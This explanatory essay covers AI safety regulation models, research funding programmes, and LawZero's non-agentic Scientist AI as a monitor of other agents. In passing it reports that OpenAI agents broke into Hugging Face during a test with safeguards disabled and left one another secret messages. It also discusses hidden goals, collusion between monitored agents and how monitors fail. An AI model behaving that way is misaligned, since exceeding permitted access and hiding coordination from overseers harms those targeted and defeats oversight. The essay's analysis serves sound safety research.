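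In their simplest model, the regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then decides how much to spend on safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. A safer product earns more revenue, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Let b be the safety of the developer's model and s the safety of the finished product. If the companies split the revenue equally and both have the simplest possible costs, their profits are

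developer: s/2 − b²

specialist: s/2 − (s − b)²

Without any rule, the developer stops at a safety level of 0.25, where one more unit of safety would cost as much as it brings in. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, raising the product's safety to 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.40, which is below its current safety of 0.50, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can then do no safety work, knowing that the specialist will do all the work needed to meet the rule, since a small profit is better for the specialist than none. The developer's revenue falls slightly but its costs fall to zero, so its profit rises from 0.19 to 0.20. The safety of the product drops to 0.40.

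| Minimum safety required | Developer's safety work | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer's model 0.50, product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by letting the specialist do the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak requirement backfires. The drop can be small, as in their example, where a requirement of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

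A requirement cannot lower safety if it is at or above the level the product would have reached anyway. But a strong requirement on the specialist alone lets the developer do just enough to keep the specialist in business, as the third row of the table shows. Requirements on both companies avoid this, and in the last row both earn more than with no rule. Each company benefits from the other's safety work, but neither can trust the other to do more than is in its own interest. The rule enforces an agreement they would have liked to make themselves, which could be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

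Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Safety again fell when the requirement was slightly below the unregulated level and applied mostly to the specialist.

The result is another reason to combine rules on uses with rules on models, but it assumes that customers will pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for a medical tool that might misdiagnose its own users' patients, but less so for a model that helps criminals attack strangers. In the second case, companies might do little safety work without a rule, so a weak rule would have less safety work to undermine, and the higher profits in the last row would also be in doubt. The result also assumes that the specialist can replace the developer's safety work, but a company that only adapts a model may be unable to fix a dangerous ability that the model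 acquired in training.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning. People discover some harms by expanding a technology and others as time passes. In each period a firm decides how far to expand the technology, and it can't reverse an expansion later. The regulator can impose taxes, caps or any combination of the two, but the firm may know more than the regulator about the danger.

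The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it escapes some of the harm or because it gets an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how much more willing the firm is, or what the firm has learned, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case.

That policy caps how far the technology may expand in each period. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose itself, given its own evidence, and adjusts later limits as evidence arrives. It does not tax the firm for anything below the limit. For example, a regulator might let a company go from 100 units of computing power to 200 this year, then allow 400 next year if tests are reassuring or keep the limit at 200 if they are not.

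The proof relies on the firm liking risk more than society does. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, and the cap does that. If the firm knows more, it might choose to stop at 150. Anything that worries it enough to slow down should worry society too, so the regulator can let it go slower without knowing why.

This argument fails if the firm is more cautious than society would want. A company might hold back a useful medical model because it would earn little from the lives saved but would suffer from any scandal.

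Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only one of the policies with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A government that promised a fixed cap for ten years would want to break its promise as soon as important evidence arrived, whereas the adaptive cap already allows for such changes. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), similarly concludes that the boundaries of regulatory sandboxes should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

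Slowing down can also give people time to reduce the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research, but is less likely to do so at larger scales. A speed limit on frontier AI, often called pacing, could support redirected development in this way.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not specify what the limit should measure. A cap on the number of customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. A cap on training might have delayed that model, but it would also have delayed whatever OpenAI learned from testing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also do not say where the limit should be or how to enforce it. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development seemed premature, since more powerful systems had not caused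 significant harm. The attack became public about six weeks later, but its financial cost was small, so it does not clearly refute their view.

### What regulators would need to know

| Model | Main policy | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Taxes by sector, or a temporary bar on the riskiest uses | The chance of a disaster, the damage in each sector and, for taxes, the share that firms would bear |
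| Gans | Liability | Afterwards, who caused the harm and how much there was |
| Laufer and colleagues | Minimum safety for both developer and specialist | How safe the product would be without a rule, and what safety costs each company |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A cap that moves with the evidence | Its own best estimate of gains and harms at each scale, and how far the firm has expanded |

Liability requires the least advance work from a government, but it may be difficult for courts to apply. If a criminal uses several AI models in one attack, the court has to work out which of them made a difference. Sector taxes require the most advance work, because the government has to estimate damage that has never happened. A temporary bar requires less precision, because a regulator only has to identify some of the most dangerous uses and delay them.

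Safety requirements are also difficult to set because no single number that everyone can observe captures an AI model's safety, although Laufer and colleagues represent it that way. Regulators would also have to estimate how safe products would be without the rule, which they can't observe once the rule is in force. Setting requirements for both the developer and the specialist makes a mistake less damaging, because the developer can no longer leave all the safety work to the specialist.

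A regulator can set a speed limit without knowing what the company knows or how much risk the company would accept, but the regulator still needs its own evidence. California's summaries of internal risk assessments could provide some, although the companies write them, and independent testing would provide more. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, slowing down is useful only if new evidence or better protection might arrive. Otherwise, the best policy is to choose one level for the technology and keep it there.

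## How public and charitable money changes what gets researched

A speed limit on AI development gives researchers more time to find ways to protect against its risks, but somebody still has to pay for the research. Governments and charities can fund it in several ways, which differ mainly in who loses money if the research fails.

### Grants, prizes, purchases and institutes

With a grant, the funder pays in advance and bears most of the loss if the project fails. Grants suit early research, when nobody can yet describe the result well enough to order it.

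A funder who offers a prize pays only for success, so competitors bear the cost of failure. A government might offer $10 million for a program that repairs 90% of the flaws in a secret set of test software. Prizes work well when success is easy to check and the best method is unclear. A prize for a model that never deceives anyone would work badly, because no judge could confirm that a model had met that goal.

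An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy, at an agreed price, a product that does not yet exist or is not yet made in the quantity needed. The developer still bears the risk that the research fails, but not the risk that nobody will buy the result. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, a market that drug companies found unattractive.

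Public procurement, meaning ordinary government purchasing, suits technology that already works but has few customers. If a health service bought only AI systems that had passed independent security tests, suppliers would have to pay for the testing and bear the risk of failing. However, large purchasers may favour large suppliers. Similarly, in Ditta's account of a Harvard event, the economist Daron Acemoglu says that tax breaks and some subsidies mainly benefit established firms, though many groundbreaking technologies come from new ones.

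Public compute gives researchers access to chips that the government pays for. As with a grant, the funder bears the loss if an experiment fails. Public compute suits experiments on large models that a university could not otherwise afford. Companies offer compute too, and Thinking Machines, an AI developer, gives safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

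A dedicated institute employs a permanent team, so its funder takes on risk for years. This arrangement suits work that depends on confidential access or a quick response. Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). OpenAI could call on Redwood within weeks because the team was already funded.

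### How far money moves scientists

Funders can pay for more research on a topic without persuading many scientists to change what they study. The economist Kyle Myers measured how much money that persuasion takes, using calls for research on specific topics from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Myers compared how much money each call offered, how close its topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. If scientists apply for distant topics only when the sums are large, those sums indicate how much they need to be offered to change direction.

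Myers writes in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%. Changes of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is much more than any common type of NIH grant provides. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the same research, scientists respond much more to funding calls that closely match their current work.

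However, Myers (2020) finds in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted funding seems to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost of redirecting them. The estimates also come from biomedical research, and a mathematician with no laboratory to rebuild might switch topics for less money.

Scientists who do switch may produce less influential work. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the researchers had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work tended to have. This was also true when outside events, including the Covid-19 pandemic, prompted the move.

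*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version, praises the data but says the paper does not explore the benefits of switching enough. It also suggests other explanations, such as changes in what journals prefer to publish. Citations are an imperfect measure here because a rarely cited paper could still prevent an accident.

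Funders can avoid both problems by supporting people before they specialise. Coefficient Giving does some of this by paying for graduate school and independent study, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. But new researchers take years to train.

Withdrawing money also has a limited effect. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines, of which Sandberg counts 61. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much American research on these cells would have appeared without the restriction, by comparing the field's trends before and after 2001 with trends in other research. Output was 35 to 40% below that estimate, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery, so the policy changed who did the research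 and where, as well as how much was done.

### Solar power and the conditions for speeding up research

Solar power is the best-known case of public support making a substitute technology competitive. If the price of a solar module falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative shipments, then

price after n doublings = starting price × 0.8ⁿ.

After five doublings, cumulative shipments are 32 times as large and the price is about 33% of what it was. If a module costs $100 at first and buyers will pay only $40, the subsidy needed is $60 per module, falling to $24 after two doublings and about $1 after four. After five, the module costs $33 and the subsidy can end. Lower prices also bring in more buyers, so the next doubling comes sooner.

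Sandberg attributes such curves partly to more experienced workers, standard designs and better production methods. He notes that survivorship bias can also contribute, because technologies that never became cheaper tend to drop out of the data. A government therefore can't assume that a product it subsidises will follow the same curve.

AI safety may not have a learning curve like solar power's, in which costs fall as production grows. Solar manufacturers make much the same product repeatedly, and buyers can measure how much electricity it produces. Safety research has no comparable unit of output. A method that works on today's models may also fail on later ones, and even a successful method may find few buyers if most of the benefit goes to other people. A learning curve is more likely for narrower products. For example, the cost of proving that a piece of software is free of certain errors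 could fall steadily as people do it more often.

Large budgets can also speed up technology. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by at least a decade, but considers them bad models because both were part of arms races and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

His conditions for success are more modest. Funders must be able to judge whether the technology will help, which is easiest when it acts directly on the problem. The field should be neglected or able to build on existing technology. A lack of research money must be part of what holds the technology back, and the result should itself be safe and spread easily. Having several funders judge independently also helps. He adds that an unglamorous subject is often a good sign.

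Software checking meets most of these conditions, while research on controlling general-purpose AI meets fewer. That research is young, and early work in a field often yields the most knowledge per dollar, but Sandberg also warns that the effects of general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge.

### The Alignment Project

Two British programmes have tried to redirect research. The first is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. It funds research on alignment, meaning how to make AI do what people intend and keep it under human control. It started with just over £15 million, and later contributions brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, and other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

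AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 projects with an average of about £450,000 each. One project applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI, another tries to make the outcome of training more predictable, and a third supports LawZero, a non-profit developing non-agentic AI.

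Many researchers clearly want this money, but that doesn't show they changed direction to get it. The largest grants were £1 million, roughly a third of Myers's $4 million. The programme probably attracted mostly people whose work was already fairly close to alignment, and several of the chosen fields, such as learning theory, are close to it. Some grants also came with compute and advice from AISI's researchers, which could make changing topics easier than money alone would.

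AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge their scientific results. The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round, which AISI expected to open that summer. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers deciding whether to change fields have to consider whether there will be money for a second project.

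### Safeguarded AI

The second programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. The idea was to use powerful AI in areas such as energy grids without having to trust it. People would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen to it. An AI would then design a controller and prove that, within the model, the controller meets the specification. A much simpler program would check the proof. The guarantee would apply to the real grid only to the extent that the model was accurate.

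ARIA planned to give one organisation £18 million to lead the machine learning work in its Safeguarded AI programme, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA decided to expand its mathematical tools instead.

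ARIA later dropped a planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, according to *Safeguarded AI*. The original case relied partly on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, leaving room for a safer way of using it. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and a revised plan came out in May 2026.

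The results that ARIA highlights are still early. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and is now testing tools with companies. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many teams for the underlying mathematics, and some of the teams have finished. The programme has not yet shown that its methods can protect a critical system in everyday use.

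Cancelling the £18 million award was probably the right decision, and many funders would have found it hard to make so late. But it also shows how quickly advances in AI can make a research plan outdated, since ARIA published the original one in early 2024. The new plan also carries a risk, because ARIA will release its tools openly and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train models that are better at writing proofs. Such models could make software safer, but they would also be more capable.

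### Replacing and relabelling

Critics of research funding object that public money may replace private money. If a company would have spent $6 million on a project and a government pays $10 million for it instead, total spending on the project rises by only $4 million. The company can then spend its $6 million on something else, including capability research.

ARIA's cancelled award shows that funders risk paying for work that AI companies would probably do anyway. The stem cell case suggests a similar risk, since states and private donors that pay more when the federal government withdraws may pay less when it returns. Neither case shows how much public or charitable money replaces other funding in AI safety, where companies keep most of their plans secret.

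Researchers can also relabel their existing work to fit a grant. A scientist who studies software reliability, for example, could describe the same project as alignment research. This is a reasonable worry because Myers found that scientists prefer funding calls close to their current work, and rewording an application takes little effort.

Funders can reduce both problems by choosing work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent investigations of the companies' accidents. They can also measure the effect of their grants. AISI, for example, could follow the applicants behind the 41 shortlisted projects it turned down as well as the 60 it funded. If most of the rejected applicants did the work with other money, the grants changed little. If most returned to their old subjects, the grants probably redirected research. The two groups would differ somewhat in quality,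 so the fairest comparison would be between projects that narrowly won funding and those that narrowly missed it.

### Safety funding and frontier spending

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown considerably. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to give, spent about $40 million on it in 2019, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Coefficient Giving, now by far the largest funder, lists 184 grants for 2025 in its AI programme. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also lists Longview, which directed more than $60 million in 2025, Macroscopic Ventures, which planned to give $100 million in a year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give $20 million to $40 million. These figures suggest at least several hundred million dollars a year, but adding them up would not give a reliable total because funders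 can count the same money twice and some support other causes.

AI companies spend far more than outside funders of safety research. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Spread over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, or 80 times outside safety funding if that funding came to a generous $1 billion a year. The comparison is rough, since much of the compute will serve customers and some will support Anthropic's own safety research.

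The funding gap may narrow as people who became rich from AI give money away. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI have sold shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Only part of this money would go to AI safety, and the amount would depend on the success of the companies whose risks safety researchers study. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80% of their value, and suspects that several existing safety funders are also heavily exposed to such a fall. Government funding depends less directly on share prices, though ministers can cut it.

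### How much spending could the risk justify?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones then asks how much of this a government should spend, given that the spending may not work very well.

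The main example assumes a one-time 1% risk of human extinction from AI, ten years from now. Money can remove at most half of this risk, and spending equal to a full year of GDP would remove half of that half. If x is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ.

Jones calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third, it was zero, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

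The main example seems inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but it would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare one year's cost with ten years of safety gains, which would make its percentages much too high.

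The answer depends on the size of the risk, as a simpler calculation shows. In Jones's example, the risk is 1%, and spending one year of GDP lowers it by a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. If the risk were 5%, the same spending would be worth $125,000 per person, more than it costs. Jones calls 1% conservative, and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

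A much smaller programme can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 3.4 million. Jones's formula, with a 1% risk, implies a reduction of about one in 8 million. But the formula assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective, dollar for dollar, than the next trillion, and in a small field the best projects could reduce the risk by far more than the formula implies. The spending could also achieve nothing if it mostly replaces other funding or pays researchers to relabel their work.

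## Building AI that does not act on its own

Much AI safety funding goes to research on the kinds of AI that companies already build. Funders can also pay to develop a substitute that would offer most of the same benefits without acting on its own. This is the most ambitious form of redirected development because it would change the product that the whole industry competes to make.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

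In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against developing AI that could replace people, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes deciding which AI to build based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is a system's ability to act without a person directing each step, generality is the range of tasks it can handle, and intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre thinks the danger is greatest when all three are high, and he wants governments to stop anyone from building such systems. He calls AI without this combination "Tool AI".

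Some systems have only one of these features. Aguirre's examples are an auction bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go (intelligence).

Systems that combine two of the three features, autonomy, generality and intelligence, are more useful and riskier than systems with only one. A self-driving car has autonomy and intelligence, but it can only drive. A cheap digital assistant that books travel and answers email unsupervised has autonomy and some generality, but it makes obvious mistakes. An "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject has generality and intelligence, but it takes no action.

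Leaving generality or autonomy out of an AI system gives people some control over it, though how much depends on how hard the missing feature is to add. Making AlphaGo general would mean building a new system, while making an oracle autonomous might take only a short program that acts on its answers. Oracles, the most useful kind of tool, are therefore probably also the easiest to make more dangerous.

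Aguirre argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by doing without systems that have all three features. For instance, narrow systems already make some scientific predictions better than people do, and medical researchers could use powerful tools to speed up their own work. He accepts that some cures would come later and that this would be a real loss. But people could still build the more powerful systems once they knew how to do it safely, and everyone except those who died waiting would then share the benefits. The argument depends on every developer waiting.

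Aguirre is less confident that governments can manage powerful tools, but he thinks they probably can if the tools stay about as capable as the best systems when he was writing. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so his assessment applies to fewer systems than it did. For tools with some autonomy, he wants guarantees like those in other safety-critical industries, including a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to believe that estimate.

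His plan needs rules, including limits on compute to prevent superintelligence. It also needs money for a government programme, which he compares to Apollo, to develop security features in chips, more secure software and mathematical proofs that features such as an off switch work.

### How Scientist AI works

Scientist AI is a much more detailed design for an oracle from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI. LawZero starts from the principle that understanding the world, however deeply, can be separated from wanting it to turn out a certain way. An AI built on this principle would be non-agentic, meaning that it would answer questions or make predictions without pursuing goals by acting in the world.

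The core of the system is a neural network called the Predictor. A user enters a statement and gets the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05. Language models instead calculate the probability of which words come next.

Training starts with sorting the data. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematics enter the dataset as facts. Almost everything else enters as a claim somebody made, with the source and date. If a website says that a supplement cures headaches, the dataset records only that the website said so.

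The Predictor then has to estimate whether such claims are true, using the records as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supplement has a 50% chance of working. A glowing review has an 80% chance of appearing if it works and a 40% chance if it doesn't, because sellers sometimes pay for praise. After one such review,

chance that it works = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%.

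This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and the 67% is called a posterior probability. An ordinary language model trained on the same review learns to write similar reviews, whereas the Predictor is supposed to learn what the review implies about the supplement. Calculating exact posteriors for every possible statement would take too much computation, so the neural network learns to approximate them.

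The Predictor can answer a question directly, which is fast but less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help answer them. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of suggestions. Users can read the suggestions to see what the answer relied on.

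Before releasing an answer, a surrounding program called the Scaffold checks whether doing so would be dangerous. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely certain harms are if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the prediction.

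The check compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, releasing the answer would multiply the odds by about 42. A forecast of hurricane damage would pass the check, because the damage is likely whether or not anyone sees the forecast.

### Why it is meant to have no goals

LawZero believes that today's models can pick up unintended goals by learning to imitate people, who have goals, and through further training that rewards answers people like. Sorting the data is meant to keep the Predictor from picking up goals through imitation. If a novelist wrote "I don't want to die," the Predictor would learn this as a fact about the novelist, and its training would not lead it to produce such sentences itself.

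To keep the Predictor from learning to influence the outcomes it predicts, LawZero requires "consequence-invariance", which means that nothing in the training may depend on what happens as a result of the Predictor's answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how Brazil will do at the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. An AI rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could also learn to make them come true.

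The Predictor therefore trains only on a fixed dataset. Its developers are not allowed to choose between two versions based on which did better after release. They can add later events to a new dataset for a future version, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, which the Scaffold's check requires.

### Judging what other systems propose to do

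The first planned use of Scientist AI is to supervise agents made by other companies. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and software would block it if that chance was too high. LawZero also wants the system to consider the agent's earlier actions, which matters because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless.

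In this role Scientist AI would be a safety technology, since customers would keep their agents and use it to make them less dangerous. It could also solve a problem with using one agent to watch another, since both agents may have unwanted goals, while a monitor with no goals would have no reason to cooperate with the agent it watches. Cooperation between agents is a realistic worry, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face left one another secret messages.

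The monitor would still need to be very accurate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would probably stop the harmful action, along with about 100 harmless ones. Many customers would respond by raising the threshold for blocking or turning the monitor off.

### The 2026 safety case

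In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument that its training method is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the Scaffold's check in place.

The argument covers harms that would take many wrong answers, or a few extremely wrong ones. To help a harmful plan along, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger each time the Scaffold asked about part of it. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few Predictors would make that particular set of errors, and that training would give them no reward for it. Their main theorem is

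chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Before any training, one could group all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

For example, suppose a plan needs ten underestimates, and one in ten Predictors makes each of them, independently of the others. Then R is one in 10 billion. Even if training made dangerous Predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in 10 million.

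The argument is that training selects for accuracy and does not favor dangerous Predictors over others that are equally accurate. It must compare Predictors with the same score, because rarity alone does not show that training will avoid the dangerous ones. Accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random neural networks, and training is supposed to find them.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the errors are independent. If a single flaw, such as a blind spot about one type of cyberattack, caused all ten underestimates, R could be close to one in ten and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Bengio and colleagues reply that errors coordinated enough to sustain a harmful plan are rare at every score, and that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the Explainer's statements or in a pattern of bad predictions. This is plausible for deliberate deception, which requires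 a consistent story, but less convincing for a shared blind spot, which requires no coordination.

The argument also depends on several assumptions:

- C and R are both small.
- The training really is consequence-invariant.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the Predictor towards harm.
- Explanations in terms of facts predict the data better than imitating what people say. This one matters mainly for accuracy.

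Even if all of these hold, the theorem defines safety by what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the dataset. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a perfect Predictor would let the Scaffold release advice to use it.

Bengio and colleagues also leave out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, inputs designed to trick the system, groups of Predictors that interact, and agents built on top of the Predictor. They admit that a model might have beliefs it can't express in words, which the Explainer would not reveal. They specify what sorting the data must achieve but don't provide a finished method. This is a large gap because the Predictor's accuracy and honesty both depend on sorting an enormous amount of text correctly.

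The case is mathematical, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, only proposes experiments to test its assumptions. One useful test would be to train many small Predictors from different random starting points and see whether their underestimates of danger tend to occur together. This could show, with fairly little computing, whether the independence assumed in the example is realistic, though it could not confirm a one-in-a-billion probability.

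### LawZero's funding

LawZero started with US$30 million from donors. By August 2025 it had raised more than US$35 million, including a grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

Governments then offered far more funding. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration*, 2026). On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada (Riehl, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

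This is a lot for a safety organisation, but Anthropic alone has committed nearly 4,000 times as much to compute. Bengio has written that LawZero has a plan to secure "billions more".

Relying on governments could also affect LawZero's independence. Riehl reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described the funding as a way to strengthen the country's AI capacity. That aim is compatible with safety research, but the two could conflict if, for example, the safest way to use a powerful Predictor were to restrict Canadian companies' access to it.

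### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known argument against this approach in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued partly on economic grounds that an agent is faster and cheaper than a tool doing the same job, because the tool has to wait for a person. If a task takes 100 steps and an employee needs ten minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. A business whose competitors use agents may be unable to accept that delay.

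An agent can also direct its own learning by deciding what to look up, which experiment to run and which calculation deserves more time. Gwern therefore expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, as well as more convenient. AI companies have since moved heavily towards agents, as he predicted.

Scientist AI deliberately gives up some of these advantages. Its developers cannot train the Predictor with rewards for completed tasks, and it cannot learn from recent events until they have a new dataset. LawZero argues that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, the argument applies to predictions, and a customer who wants a program written and tested is paying for finished work.

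A non-agentic system could still compete where customers mainly want a reliable answer, as in medical diagnosis or forecasting. In these markets a person often has to make the final decision anyway, so autonomy saves less time. LawZero also expects non-agentic systems to help scientists by suggesting hypotheses.

However, anyone with full access to a good Predictor could use it to build an agent. A simple program could list possible actions, query the Predictor for the one most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query and repeat. The whole system would pursue a goal even if the Predictor had none.

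Bengio and colleagues accept this, and LawZero is working on agentic extensions. They propose putting the agency in ordinary code, where people can read the goals and inspect the rules, and having the Predictor check each action. This would be a real improvement on an agent whose goals are hidden inside a neural network. But the same paper cites arguments that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and seek power. A visible goal could have this effect too, so safety would still depend heavily on the Predictor's checks.

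The answer does not help if the person writing the program intends harm and leaves out the checks. This is why Aguirre wants strict limits on the public release of powerful models. LawZero could keep the Predictor on its own servers and let outsiders use it only through the Scaffold. That would make misuse harder, but customers and governments would have to trust LawZero to run it.

### Adoption and Bengio's call to slow down

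AI that does not act on its own reduces risk only if developers adopt it in place of autonomous systems. Partial adoption would help but might leave a serious danger. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with an autonomous system. The combined risk is about 9.6% a year. If four of them switched to a completely safe substitute, it would fall to 2%, provided the fifth did not change its behaviour. But as the only remaining seller of autonomous systems, the fifth might expand quickly.

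Supervising existing agents avoids part of this problem, because customers could keep the products they prefer. Companies would still have to install the monitor and put up with delays and false alarms. A monitor sold to customers would also miss accidents in developers' own laboratories, such as the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test with some safeguards turned off. Developers would have to use the monitor internally to prevent those accidents, and no law described so far in California, New York or the EU specifically requires an independent monitor.

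Bengio turned to building an alternative after trying to slow the industry down. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, he was the lead signatory of an open letter asking companies to pause for six months, and in 2024, after the companies had carried on, he began the work that became LawZero. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio blames competition between companies and countries for pushing them to accelerate without enough caution, but LawZero does not remove that pressure.

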